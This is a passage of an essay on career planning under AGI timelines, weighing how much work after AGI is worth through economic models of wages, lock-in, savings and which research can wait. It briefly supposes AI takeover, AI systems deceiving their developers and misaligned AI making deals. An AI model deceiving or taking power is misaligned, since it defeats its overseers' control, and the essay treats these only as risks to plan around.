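The post's example is a two-year master's in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, that makes a person 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If she treats a median of late 2033 as a deadline, she can work seven years without the degree or five years with it. Five years at 1.4 times the output equal seven years of ordinary work, so the two plans tie. With Greenblatt's spread, she loses at most 15%, the share of importance that falls before 2029, and gains 18%, which is 40% of the 45% that falls between 2029 and 2036. The degree is now slightly better, although no forecast of AI's abilities has changed. The post then gives extra weight to work in short timelines, which reverses the result.

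Todd had made a similar point in 2023, writing in the thread under Lawsen's post that "what matters is time until the x-risk". An existential risk, or x-risk, is a danger of human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's prospects. For someone working to prevent such a catastrophe, the deadline is the last moment when she can still help. That moment may come before AI passes any of the Metaculus tests, or long after it has passed them all. Of the thresholds above, Ord's first example, AI that could take over if it were misaligned, is the closest to her deadline. Someone preparing a government for mass unemployment would need a forecast of Ord's second example.

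## What human labour is worth once AI can do the same work

People who set w to 0 often reason that AI will do their work better and more cheaply, so their own work will stop mattering. Economists have studied the closely related question of what people will earn once machines can do every job. Their models usually give a wage above zero, but differ on whether it would be enough to live on. Wages are also an unreliable guide to how much good a person's work does.

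### Paying people for the compute they save

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines where an economy with AGI ends up in the long run. Restrepo is an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic. He assumes that AGI can do all valuable work, including physical work through machines it controls, as long as it has enough computing power, or *compute*. For each kind of work, the amount done is

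**X = L + Q/α**

where L is the number of people doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one person. AGI makes α finite for every kind of work. It could still be so large that replacing people in some jobs would waste compute. Restrepo also assumes that the total supply of compute keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work grows too, or its price rises without limit. His likely examples include energy production, logistics, science and national defence. The economy can grow forever without any more *accessory* work, such as crafts, literature, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. Restrepo used the term "accessory" in a July draft, where he first set out the argument, and changed it to "supplementary" in the October version.

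In this model, AI eventually does every bottleneck task. If only people did one of these tasks, it would hold back the whole economy, because compute would keep expanding everything else while the supply of people stayed fixed. The task's value would rise until it was worth using compute to do it. People might keep doing the task alongside AI. There might also be some accessory work that only people do, because there are already plenty of people to do it and compute is more useful elsewhere.

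From then on, a person's work is interchangeable with the compute that would replace her. In the simplest case, where every task is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skills, total output is

**Y = A × (Q + C × H)**

Output is A × (Q + C × H). Q is now the economy's total compute, H is the number of workers, A is the output from one unit of compute, and C is the compute needed to replace one worker in the job where she saves the most compute. Before AGI, better machines could make each worker more productive. In this formula, the contributions of workers and compute are added together, so each worker contributes A × C however much compute there is. In a competitive market, that is her wage. People who do accessory work that has not been automated earn less, since otherwise it would be profitable to replace them.

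Suppose it takes 10 units of compute to replace a worker, and each unit produces $2 of output an hour. A worker earns $20 an hour. With 100 workers and 1,000 units of compute, the economy produces $4,000 an hour, and half of it goes to workers. With 99,000 units of compute, it produces $200,000 an hour. Each worker still earns $20 an hour, but together they receive only 1% of output.

Labour's share of output eventually becomes far smaller with the figures Restrepo cites. The highest estimate he gives for a human brain is 10^18 operations a second, and he reports that the economy's compute could one day reach 10^54. Eight billion people would supply at most 8 × 10^27, so labour's share would be at most 8 × 10^-27.

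Labour's share could take a long time to shrink. Restrepo puts the world's current compute at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. On these numbers, compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to equal all human brains together. Labour's share will shrink sooner if AI can do a person's job with much less compute than a brain uses.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as 1% of workers used to earn. If they earned less than this in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output. But output in a competitive economy is already as high as it can be, so their wages must be at least as high as before.

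The argument's weakness is that the zone needs land and energy, and the AGI economy could outbid it for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails if such resources are scarce. He replies that AGI would help expand their supply, and that the sum of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would still rise. But a worker who owns no land may not benefit from that rise. Even if total wages rise, some people's wages can fall suddenly when AI learns the last task that required their skill.

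### Why the last 1% of tasks matters

In the May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd described a result from another economic model, *GATE* (2025), built by the research group Epoch AI. In his example, AI can do 10% of tasks in 2026 and all of them by about 2030 or 2032. Wages rise tenfold and keep rising for several years after AI can do everything, because AI takes time to spread through the economy, and then they crash. But if humans always do 1% of tasks, wages keep rising and everyone ends up working on that 1%.

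As Epoch AI explains in its announcement of the model, compute runs "digital workers", who combine with human labour, capital and natural resources to produce output. The tasks are complements: more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. A small version of the formula shows why this matters. Imagine 100 equally important tasks and 100 people who can switch freely between them. For each task that AI can do, it supplies as much work as a million people. *GATE* has a parameter for how easily one task can substitute for another. At a value of −1, the economy's total labour input is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on the tasks:

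**Labour input = 100 ÷ (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₀₀)**

| Tasks AI can do | People on each remaining task | Total labour input | Added by one more person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 90 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| 99 | 100 | 9,900 | 98 |
| 100 | none left | 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

When AI can do 99 tasks, one more person adds nearly 10,000 times as much as she did before AI, because the last task limits the output of the whole economy. Once AI can do that task too, she is one more worker among 100 million digital ones. Total labour input is about 100 times higher than in the row above, but her contribution has dropped back to 0.01.

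Wages wouldn't follow the last column exactly, because output also depends on capital and natural resources. If an enormous digital workforce has to share a limited supply of land and materials, each extra worker adds less, and wages could fall below where they started. In the 99% case, there is also a limit to how far wages can rise, because one more person can never add more than 100, however much work AI does on the other 99 tasks. *GATE* leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, so under its equations wages would eventually plateau at a very high level.

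The table also assumes, as *GATE* does by default, that people can change jobs easily. Users can instead choose a setting in which each worker is stuck with her original task. In the small version, the one person already doing the last human task would then become extremely valuable, while the other 99 would add almost nothing.

Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are not forecasts and that the general patterns are more trustworthy than the numbers. *GATE* doesn't list wages among its main outputs, so the tenfold rise rests on Todd's account. The difference between 99% and 100% is easier to check because it follows from the way the model combines tasks.

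However, reserving some tasks for humans may not protect wages in time to help a particular person. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes scenarios from a model Korinek built with the economist Donghyun Suh. If AI takes 20 years to automate all work, wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, wages start to collapse in the third year.

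In another of their scenarios, AI takes over a large amount of work at once, but people keep doing some tasks indefinitely. Wages still collapse, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining jobs before there is enough capital to make them productive there. Wages recover as capital accumulates, but a graduate whose best working years fell within the slump would benefit little from the recovery.

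### What might stay human

Todd points out that something like 99% automation has happened before. Almost everyone used to work in agriculture, but only a couple of percent do now, and the work that wasn't automated expanded to fill the economy. After AGI, one remaining task might be oversight. A person might tell thousands of AI systems what she wants and check what they have done.

Human labour may also keep some value in what Alex Imas, cited by Todd, calls relational jobs, where customers want the work partly because a human does it. People tend to buy more of such work as they get richer. Korinek's examples include therapy, childcare and religious services, and he doubts that football fans would be as impressed by robots, even ones that could beat a human team.

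Restrepo doubts that people will keep preferring human therapists and doctors. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a team of superhuman experts were available at any hour, or deny a sick child a better diagnosis. In his model, a preference for human workers only raises the amount of compute needed to replace them. This argument is persuasive for medicine, where patients mainly want to get better, but less so for a football match or a religious rite, where replacing the person changes what people came for.

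The law also reserves some jobs for humans. Politicians, judges and company officers currently have to be human, and many medical and legal services require a human professional. The reasons for this can be moral as well as practical. If AI came to make fewer mistakes than human judges, accuracy would no longer be a reason to keep them, but someone could still believe that only a human has the right to sentence another human.

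Korinek expects most of these protections to weaken. Legislators can change laws, people can learn to trust machines, and customers who insist on a human may have to accept service that falls further behind the best available. He makes a stronger case for keeping people as the final judges of whether AI behaves as humans want, because human values change and AI systems that only checked each other could drift away from them. But he thinks people may become less necessary even in this role as AI gets better at understanding human values.

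Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people good wages, though some economists find it reassuring. The principle is that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, which implies that people would have something to sell, but not that they would get a good price for it. Korinek points out that horses still have a comparative advantage over humans at some things, yet the combustion engine made horses far less valuable. Todd thinks that if energy is limited and AI can produce much more with it than people can, wages could fall without limit relative to everything else.

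If AI can do an hour of a worker's job for five cents, an employer who cares only about the result won't pay her more than that. Her wage would still be above zero, as in Restrepo's model, but it might not buy the food she needs for that hour. Restrepo's argument about total wages doesn't rule this out, because growing food takes land and energy.

### Wages and impact

Someone who couldn't earn a useful wage could still work. Todd expects that many people would live on a basic income or their investments, and Korinek thinks that a small share of AGI's output could support people whose work has lost its market value. For a career plan, the important question is whether unpaid work would do any good, because w depends on how much good an extra hour of work adds rather than on the wage a buyer will pay for it.

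Korinek expects some professionals to become a "human veneer" for AI, passing on its advice because their own judgement would often make it worse. Suppose the law requires a doctor to sign every diagnosis, and hospitals pay $300 an hour because doctors are scarce. A doctor signs whatever the AI writes, and if she resigned, the hospital would hire another who did the same. She might earn more than she did before AGI, but she makes almost no difference to patients, so her w is close to 0.

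Conversely, an hour of work with no market value can do a great deal of good. Suppose a company asks twelve members of the public to decide whether its AI systems may lie to users for the users' own good. Thousands apply, so the company pays nothing. One member notices a harm that the AI and the other members have missed, and she persuades the panel to change a rule that governs millions of AI systems. Most members of such panels would change nothing, and there may be few decisions this important left after AGI.

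Even when pay and impact are closely linked, Restrepo's model can support either a high or a low w. If someone earns money to give away, and the good she does is proportional to what her donations buy, his result on total wages implies that w averages at least 1, unless a richer world needs her money less. If she instead wants to influence society's direction, her share of all work may matter more. In the model that share falls towards zero, and w might too.

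The value of w can vary widely within a single job, such as AI safety research. Todd suggests that once AI can do AI research, each leading company could run the equivalent of perhaps 10 million researchers. Suppose 10,000 people work on safety before AGI, and one company then assigns a tenth of its digital researchers to the same problems. The total rises from 10,000 to about a million. If each doubling of the total adds the same amount of progress, one extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the total, so it falls to about a hundredth of its earlier value. With w at 0.01, the graduate's 10-unit year at even odds of AGI is worth 5.05 units, almost the same as the 5 units it would be worth with w at 0.

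But the company might assign only one digital researcher in a thousand to safety and use the rest to make its products more capable. The total would then be 20,000, and w would be 0.5, or lower if the digital researchers were also better than the human ones. The company's AI is equally capable in both cases, so to work out what her work would be worth, the graduate needs to know both whether AI can do her job and whether anyone would use it to do so.

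## What work after AGI could still change

To put a number on w, the graduate has to guess what kind of world AGI would bring. Her job in AI policy could be useless in one such world and more important than ever in another. She can allow for this by taking an average:

**w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + p₃w₃ + p₄w₄**

Each p is the probability of an outcome, given that AGI has arrived, and the w beside it is that outcome's weight. Four outcomes cover most of what people expect: a catastrophe that leaves nobody to do work, a rapid lock-in after which people can change very little, a slow or contested transition in which people still make the decisions, and a world that has AGI by some definition but still has most of its old problems.

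### When nobody could change much

Work has no value after human extinction, and almost none if people survive but permanently lose power to AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that a failure to control advanced AI would lead to extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. The paper also lists engineered pandemics, swarms of insect-sized armed drones and far larger nuclear arsenals, so the total risk of catastrophe is higher than the risk of an AI takeover. For people who think a takeover is the most likely result of building superintelligence, that outcome alone makes w small.

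But the catastrophe might come some time after AGI arrives. If AGI arrived in 2031 and an AI takeover followed in 2034, people would have three years to try to prevent it, and their work in those years could matter enormously. A disaster that killed most people would also leave the survivors with plenty of important work, though probably not the work they had trained for.

Lock-in could make w small even if nobody died. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which lock-in happens at a particular time if the long-run outcome of some feature of the world is substantially uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Lock-in is therefore a matter of degree.

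Forethought explains how a government that dominated the world could make its constitution last indefinitely. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution. It would put that AGI in charge of the police and the army, or build police and military robots that obeyed the constitution. It would store copies of the AGI in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because the AGI might change as it learned, the government would reload the original version from time to time to check the others and settle disagreements about what the constitution meant.

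In the past, rulers died and their successors had different values. Advanced AI might remove this limit as well, by extending rulers' lives or by letting them copy themselves as digital minds. Rulers might also choose the preferences of the AI systems that made up most of the population, which would make it hopeless to try to change the public's mind. A person could still run a local charity in such a world, but if her career was about how society governs itself, her w would be close to 0.

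Forethought thinks a single dominant power is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, but it isn't confident that lock-in will happen. It expects the technologies that make lock-in possible to arrive over "just years or decades". It also estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. w needn't equal the two-thirds that would remain in 2100, because some of that uncertainty could be about things nobody can influence. But the estimate suggests that lock-in is more likely to happen gradually during a graduate's career than all at once when AGI arrives. Her work might count for more than usual in the years between AGI and lock-in.

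### When people would still have plenty to do

In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) predicts that people will have to rebuild all their institutions, which he calls the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. One of his examples is the think tanks, charities and lobby groups around Washington. One such organization has advertised for a single person to use AI agents to do as much work as a whole think tank used to. Cowen thinks this is probably already possible.

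He doesn't think anyone knows how long the rebuilding will take, but he is sure it will take more than a year or two, because people are slow. The United States needed 40 years to distribute electricity well, and he expects AI to take less time. His view is consistent with anything from three to 40 years, and the upper end would cover a graduate's entire career. The comparison with electricity is fairly weak evidence, because electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory, whereas AI could help people redesign a ministry. But a minister would still have to approve the plan, and a parliament might have to vote for it.

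Cowen also warns that people could design new institutions badly. In Buffalo, New York, he finds the buildings from before 1940 gorgeous and those from after the Second World War horrible, even though the country was rich and good at building when the later ones went up. If new institutions could vary as much in quality as these buildings, the people who design them would matter a great deal.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that a century's worth of technological progress will probably happen within a decade, unless people agree to slow AI down. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI's total thinking grows more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI does as much thinking as people do, it will therefore provide nearly all further growth. In the paper's simple model, a thousandfold increase in research effort is enough for a century of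 progress in ten years. The paper raises this to ten thousandfold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. It estimates that AI research effort could increase ten-billion-fold in the decade after AI matches humans, even if computing power stopped growing.

That leaves a huge margin for error, but the conclusion still depends on how much extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The decade in question starts soon after AI matches human researchers, perhaps a few years later, and not in 2025, when the paper appeared. The paper's forecast is compatible with Cowen's, because laboratories could speed up while courts and parliaments kept their usual pace. People would then have many unsettled questions and very little time for each.

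AGI might also arrive without changing much at first. An AI system could pass all the tests in the weaker Metaculus question while poverty, disease and the threat of war remained. Cowen doubts that AGI is well defined and thinks AI's power grows along a continuum. If he is right, there may be no single day on which ordinary work stops mattering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that some people, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, expect AGI soon but don't expect it to transform the world. Neither Andreessen nor Cowen is forecasting that most problems will remain for decades after AGI. But if a forecast uses a definition of AGI that is easy to meet, most problems will almost certainly remain a year after the date it gives for AGI's arrival.

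In that world, w would be close to 1, though lower in jobs that AI had mostly taken over and possibly higher where AI made people more productive. This would last until much more capable AI arrived, perhaps two or three years later according to the Metaculus forecasts. Then one of the other three outcomes would follow.

### How low and how high w could go

A person can expect humanity to survive AGI and still set w close to 0. Most people have influence today because somebody needs their labour. Workers can strike, officials can resign and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that wants a strong economy has good reason to educate its citizens and give them some freedom. If AI ran the economy, the civil service and the army, a ruler could ignore all of these people. The ruler would also not need human advice if AI gave better advice in seconds.

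Some kinds of bargain might also disappear. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing, before either has superintelligence, that the winner of the race will share power with the loser. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to make the deal. If the distribution of power is settled this quickly, w would be about 0 from the first year onwards for nearly everyone who works on such questions.

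This argument holds only if AI replaces people in the army and the civil service very soon after it becomes able to. On the day AGI arrives, there will still be elections and courts, and most soldiers will still be human. People working in the first few years after AGI could influence whether AI replaces those soldiers.

Work in those years could even be worth more than it is now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that many of history's most important decisions will come close together. People would have to decide who controls automated armies, how to defend against new weapons, who may claim resources in space, and whether digital minds should have rights. If each copy of an AI got one vote, for example, the AI that copied itself fastest would have the most political power. The paper defines a "grand challenge" as a development whose handling changes the expected value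 of the future by at least 0.1% of the gap between extinction and an almost perfect outcome.

A faster pace wouldn't raise w by itself. Suppose there were ten times as many decisions each year, and a person's influence on each one depended on how long she could spend on it. She would have a tenth of the time for each, so her total influence would stay the same. The paper compares such a period to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. For w to rise above 1, the decisions would have to be more important than today's, or she would have to get more done in an hour.

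AI agents could help her with that, but the benefit depends on who else has them. Suppose 100 people are trying to influence a law, each has 1% of the influence, and agents make a person 50 times as productive. If all 100 use agents, each still has 1%. If only ten do, each of the ten has about 8.5% (50/590), and the other 90 have less than 0.2% each. She would get the full 50-fold benefit only in work where she isn't competing with others, such as testing a safety measure that nobody else was going to test.

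People may also see much more clearly what needs doing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the last hundred years of history compressed into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in the middle of 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. A campaigner for arms control in 1925 would have had little reason to prepare for atomic bombs, which existed only in fiction, but by late 1926 she would know what to work on. But so would many other people, making the problem less neglected.

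A high w may add little to the value of a whole career if it doesn't last. If a year's work is worth three times its ordinary value for three years after AGI and nothing for the next 27, the average over the 30 years is only 0.3, assuming her output would have been the same each year.

### Newcomers and people already in position

In the compressed history, only 200 days would pass between the discovery of fission and the bomb. A physicist with friends in government could do a lot in that time, but a student who started a physics degree when she heard about fission would finish too late to contribute. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum, so he would have to rely on the people already in the room.

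*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that political terms and chief executives' tenures usually last for years, and that finding a replacement can take months or years. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a president's four-year term would cover 40 years of progress at the old rate. The people in office when AGI arrived might therefore make most of the big decisions. Learning the background also takes time, so people who hadn't already studied the subject might never catch up.

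AGI could also stop people from advancing in their careers. Suppose an official's influence normally grows from 1 unit a year at the start of her career to 10 after fifteen years, and that influence is worth three times as much after AGI. An official who already has 10 units would have the equivalent of 30, so her w would be 3. A newcomer who had 2 units when AGI arrived and was never promoted again would have the equivalent of 6. In the year when she would otherwise have reached 10, her w would be 0.6, so she would do less good that year than she would have done without AGI, even though influence was worth more.

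Cowen's talk gives newcomers some reason for hope. He describes a 15-year-old boy with terrible grades who has started a company that uses AI agents. Cowen thinks the boy has a reasonably high chance of doing very well. He calls such people "AI maniacs" and expects them to outcompete the successful professionals who went to the right schools and followed the rules. He suggests two-thirds of these professionals could lose their place within 20 to 25 years.

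But Cowen expects the opposite for intellectuals. He can keep his audience because people already care what he thinks, but he predicts that far fewer young people will be able to build one, since AI is better at knowing things. He now makes about 2.5 times as many in-person appearances as he did before GPT-4 came out, because he believes people will compete on personal presence.

A newcomer's prospects therefore depend on what gives people influence in her field. She could overtake her seniors within a year or two if it is skill with AI, but probably couldn't if it is an office, a security clearance or twenty years of trust. Influence in much of government comes from these, so a graduate going into AI policy should probably expect a w closer to 0.6 than to 3, even if she is confident that the transition will be slow.

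### Keeping money for after AGI

Someone who expects her labour to lose its value could preserve some of that value by earning money now and spending it after AGI. Today, even rich people struggle to hire the best researchers, because there are very few of them, they are often hard to identify, and many care more about their own projects than about a higher salary. After AGI, a company could run as many copies of the best AI researcher as its computers could support, and each copy would work on whatever the customer wanted. Money would therefore buy results more easily than it does now. If wealth also determined who had influence in a locked-in world, people without savings might have no say in it.

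However, an AI takeover would make the savings worthless, and a war or a new government could wipe them out. They would also compete with a lot of other money. If property rights last, most of the world's wealth will still be there after AGI, because people save for their own reasons. Very little of that wealth goes to AI safety now.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much this could matter. Suppose a woman has $1 million and the world's total wealth is $500 trillion, so she owns 2 billionths of it. Suppose also that good investments offset her risk of losing everything, so her expected share after AGI is the same. Most other owners would probably spend their money on themselves and their families, so if she wants to help strangers or future generations, her share of the influence over how they fare might be ten times as large, or 20 billionths. Assume that this influence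 improves the future by the same fraction of its potential value.

She could give the $1 million to AI safety instead. Suppose that the field would otherwise receive $10 billion before it is too late to help, and that another $10 billion would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Her gift is a ten-thousandth of that, so it would cut the risk by one in a million, or 1,000 billionths. Giving now would be 50 times as good as saving.

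Saving would be better than giving before AGI only if the extra $10 billion cut the risk by less than 0.02 percentage points. Someone who thinks that money for AI safety achieves almost nothing could believe that. To favour saving, they would also need to think that their own spending after AGI would be at least as well informed. For most people who worry about AI, the calculation favours giving before AGI, though the inputs are too uncertain to rely on the figure of 50.

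If useful work after AGI is often unpaid, a person with a few years of living expenses saved could still do it. Her savings would raise her own w whether or not large fortunes kept their influence.

### An average over the four outcomes

The table below combines the four outcomes for a newcomer and for someone already in an influential position. All the numbers are illustrative. The weights for a slow transition come from the example of the two officials, and the probabilities are only there to show how the calculation works.

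| Outcome, given AGI | Probability | Newcomer's weight | Adds to her w | Weight for someone in position | Adds to her w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rapid lock-in | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Slow or contested transition | 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 | 3 | 1.20 |
| AGI by some definition, most problems persist | 25% | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| **Average (w)** | **100%** | | **0.46** | | **1.42** |

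The newcomer should count a year of work after AGI as a bit less than half an ordinary year, and the person in position as nearly one and a half. Both give catastrophe and rapid lock-in a combined chance of 35%, and the difference comes entirely from the slow transition.

A more pessimistic newcomer might give catastrophe 60%, rapid lock-in 20% and the other two outcomes 10% each, which makes her w 0.16 with the same weights. Another newcomer might make the same predictions about AI but take her arrival date from the weaker Metaculus question. For the first year or two after that date, she might give an 80% chance that most problems persist, 10% to a slow transition and 5% to each of the other outcomes, which makes her w about 0.7. The earlier example of a year's training with a five-year horizon broke even at a w of one-third, so the pessimist should skip that training and the other newcomer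 should take it, even though they differ only in what they call AGI. In practice, the easier definition would also bring an earlier arrival date, which would offset some of the difference.

These figures are for the early years after AGI. If people had settled most of the new institutions by ten years after AGI, the newcomer's weight in a slow transition might fall from 0.6 to 0.1, which would lower the w of 0.46 in the table to 0.26. If output stayed constant for 30 years after AGI, w would average about 0.33 over that period.

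## Work done before AGI whose results arrive afterwards

The weight w covers work that people do after AGI, but work they do before AGI can also have its effect afterwards. A researcher might finish a study in 2027 that doctors first use in 2035. If AGI arrives in 2031, she could count the study in full because she did the work before AGI, or as zero because nobody benefits until after it. Ord used the date of the effect when he valued his book, which is usually the better choice. But the study's value also depends on when AI would have produced the same result without her, which might be by 2035 or not until 2045.

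### The value of having a result sooner

The study is worth the difference between a world that has it and a world that has to wait for somebody else to produce it:

**Value = b × (N − R) + E**

R is the year people start using the result, and N is the year they would have had it without her, whether from AI or from other researchers. The result does b units of good each year. If N comes before R, the first term is zero. E is any difference her work still makes after year N.

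Suppose that in year 2 a chemist finishes her laboratory work on a cheaper way to make a drug. Factory tests take two more years, so patients benefit from year 4. AGI arrives in year 3, and AI soon starts on the same problem. Without her work, the AI's method would be in use by year 7. If the cheaper drug does 10 units of good a year, her work is worth 3 × 10 = 30 units. Counting everything after AGI as worthless would give 0, because patients get all of the benefit after AGI. In a world without AGI, other chemists would have found the method by year 14 and her work would be worth 100 units, so AGI removes 70% of its value.

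With AGI, a delay also removes a larger share of the value of her work. If the factory tests took two years longer, that value would fall from 30 units to 10. Without AGI, the same delay would reduce it from 100 to 80.

She won't know in advance when AI would supply the method. She might give a 25% chance that AI supplies it before year 4, a 50% chance that AI supplies it in year 7, and a 25% chance that other chemists find it first, in year 14. She then gains 0, 3 or 10 years, for an average of 4 years, or 40 units. Using only the median date would give 30 units. Relying on the median is also a mistake when planning a career around AGI, but the relevant date here is when AI would supply this particular result.

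The lasting effect can be much larger than the benefit of a few extra years. Suppose the dates are the same, but she is developing a test that shows whether an AI system is deceiving its developers. In year 5, a company will decide whether to let its AI run research without supervision. If her test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing that decision, and the better decision is worth a million units, E is 1,000 units. AI's version of the test would come too late, in year 7. If the company instead decided in year 8, AI would supply the test in time anyway, and E would be 0.

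### When everything speeds up

Nikola Jurkovic took a much stricter view in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* (2024). He advised people to work only on things that must be finished before AGI, because "AGI can do the rest". He defines AGI as AI that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He accepted that people and AI might still work together for about a year after AGI, but he didn't think this affected the advice. His median estimate for AGI was the end of 2027. He moved it to the end of 2029 in February 2026, and has since moved it back to around the end of 2027.

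One commenter was sceptical but described how Jurkovic could be right. The faster productivity grows, the less valuable it is to start a long project early. If AI could improve itself without waiting for people, for example, it might invent better renewable energy so quickly that today's work on climate change would add little. The commenter also suggested that if AGI is close and progress towards it is smooth, productivity may already be growing so fast that any project taking three years or more has negligible value.

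Suppose a project needs seven years of work at today's speed, and the speed of work doubles every year. A team that starts now does 1 year's worth of work in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, and finishes at the end of year 3. A team that starts a year later has done 6 years' worth by the end of year 3. It does the last year's worth at eight times today's speed, so it finishes about six and a half weeks after the first team. At a constant speed, the first team would have finished a full year before the second.

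The argument is good for projects that do speed up like this, such as writing software, but much weaker for projects that have to wait for a crop to grow or a parliament to vote. If AI invented a better solar panel, people or robots would still need to build and install it. The commenter ended up leaning against Jurkovic's claim, partly because AI progress might be gradual and productivity might grow at an ordinary rate.

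### Which questions people can leave to AI

*Which questions can't we punt?* applies a more selective version of this idea to AI strategy research, the study of what decisions people will face about AI and how they should make them. Punting a question means leaving it for later. Lizka, a researcher at Forethought, posted the piece on the Effective Altruism Forum on 23 February 2026 on behalf of several authors.

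They start from the fact that there are more open questions than today's researchers have time for. At some point, AI and greater public attention will add far more capacity for this research. Work done now could then be many times less valuable, unless it helps before that point or makes AI's help arrive sooner or work better. They therefore want researchers to concentrate on decisions people will have to make before AI can help. They define this early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's level. They guess that this will take five years, but think it could take anywhere from one and a half to 15.

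For a question about a later stage of AI, their starting assumption is that it can wait. Somebody who wants to work on it now should have a specific reason why it can't, and it isn't enough to say that the whole area is important and neglected. But most areas contain some questions that can wait and others that may not:

| Area | Can probably wait | May need work now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Laws for living alongside superintelligent AI | Rules for managing weaker AI systems |
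| AI safety | Plans that assume superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder work |
| Seizures of power | Defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Preventing earlier coups, and building coalitions against later ones |
| Deals with AI systems | Exactly which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI systems able to make deals will exist by the time people want to make them |
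| Welfare of AI systems | How companies should respond to different reports AI systems give about themselves | When AI systems might deserve moral concern, and which early decisions would be hard to reverse |

The post also lists urgent questions outside these areas. Some of today's checks on power may stop working once AI does much of the work of government and business. People need to predict which ones will fail and repair them beforehand. They may also be able to influence which uses of AI develop first, and the authors think this could be one of the most powerful ways to affect the transition.

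Some very abstract work also belongs in this category, because AI may learn to do strategic research with existing concepts before it is good at devising new ones. If so, a person who works out a better way to think about AI systems made up of many smaller systems could still be useful after AI has taken over most other research in the field. One commenter doubted this, because such work is slow and hard to evaluate.

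The authors still recommend a low-effort first attempt at the questions that can wait, in case they are wrong about what AI will be able to do in time. The commenter who had doubts about the abstract work gave another reason to try. It may be easier to get good research out of AI if you have done some of that research yourself, just as it is easier to hire for a job you know how to do.

### A discount or a different plan

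One commenter agreed that AI's future help should influence what people work on, but thought it shouldn't rule topics out. The commenter imagined a question with a 50% chance of getting over 100 times as much work from AI before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance of getting no appreciable extra work. A researcher's contribution now would be worth less than 1% of its usual value in the first case and its full value in the second, which averages to about half. The best topic of one kind is quite often more than twice as good as the best topic of another, so a researcher could reasonably stay with the better topic even after halving its value.

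If there is a 90% chance that AI will help, the topic keeps only about a tenth of its value, which is a much better reason to switch. But the reader thought that people could rarely be more than 90% confident. The company with the best AI might not use it for this research or let outsiders use it. AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy. People might also need the answer early, because persuading others takes time.

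The same reasoning shows how a whole field could divide its effort. Suppose two topics are equally important, and each doubling of the work on a topic adds the same amount of value. AI definitely won't help with the first in time, but has a 50% chance of helping with the second. A field of 150 researchers should then put 100 on the first and 50 on the second. If the chance of help were 90%, the second should still get a tenth as many people as the first, which is considerably more than a small first attempt.

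One author accepted the arithmetic but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about it. If the work matters only in worlds where AI's help doesn't come in time, a researcher should plan specifically for those worlds. They would probably be worse than the others, but a person might have more or less influence over them. It might also be possible to make AI's help arrive in time, which could be better than answering the question without it. The author also thought that more than 90% confidence was often reasonable. Before the industrial revolution, somebody could have safely predicted that people would be much better able to think about space strategy by the time anyone went to the moon.

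The reader agreed that planning for those worlds was technically correct, and also that changing whether the help came could be important. A researcher can quite easily carry out a project as though no AI advice will be available. Choosing between topics this way is harder, because she has to guess how much good each would do in worlds she knows little about.

The two approaches can give very different values. Suppose a topic is worth 100 units before the discount, and a 90% chance of AI help reduces that to 10. If the answer would do 500 units of good in worlds without AI help, the topic is worth 50. If those worlds are nearly hopeless and the answer would do only 20 units of good, the topic is worth 2. The discount is a reasonable default for someone who can't say which case is more likely.

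### Four kinds of work

The commenter who questioned Jurkovic's claim argued against leaving basic research to AI, even though such research often has no visible application for years. A world with AGI might keep devoting part of its resources to basic research, the commenter reasoned, and it would still benefit from starting further ahead.

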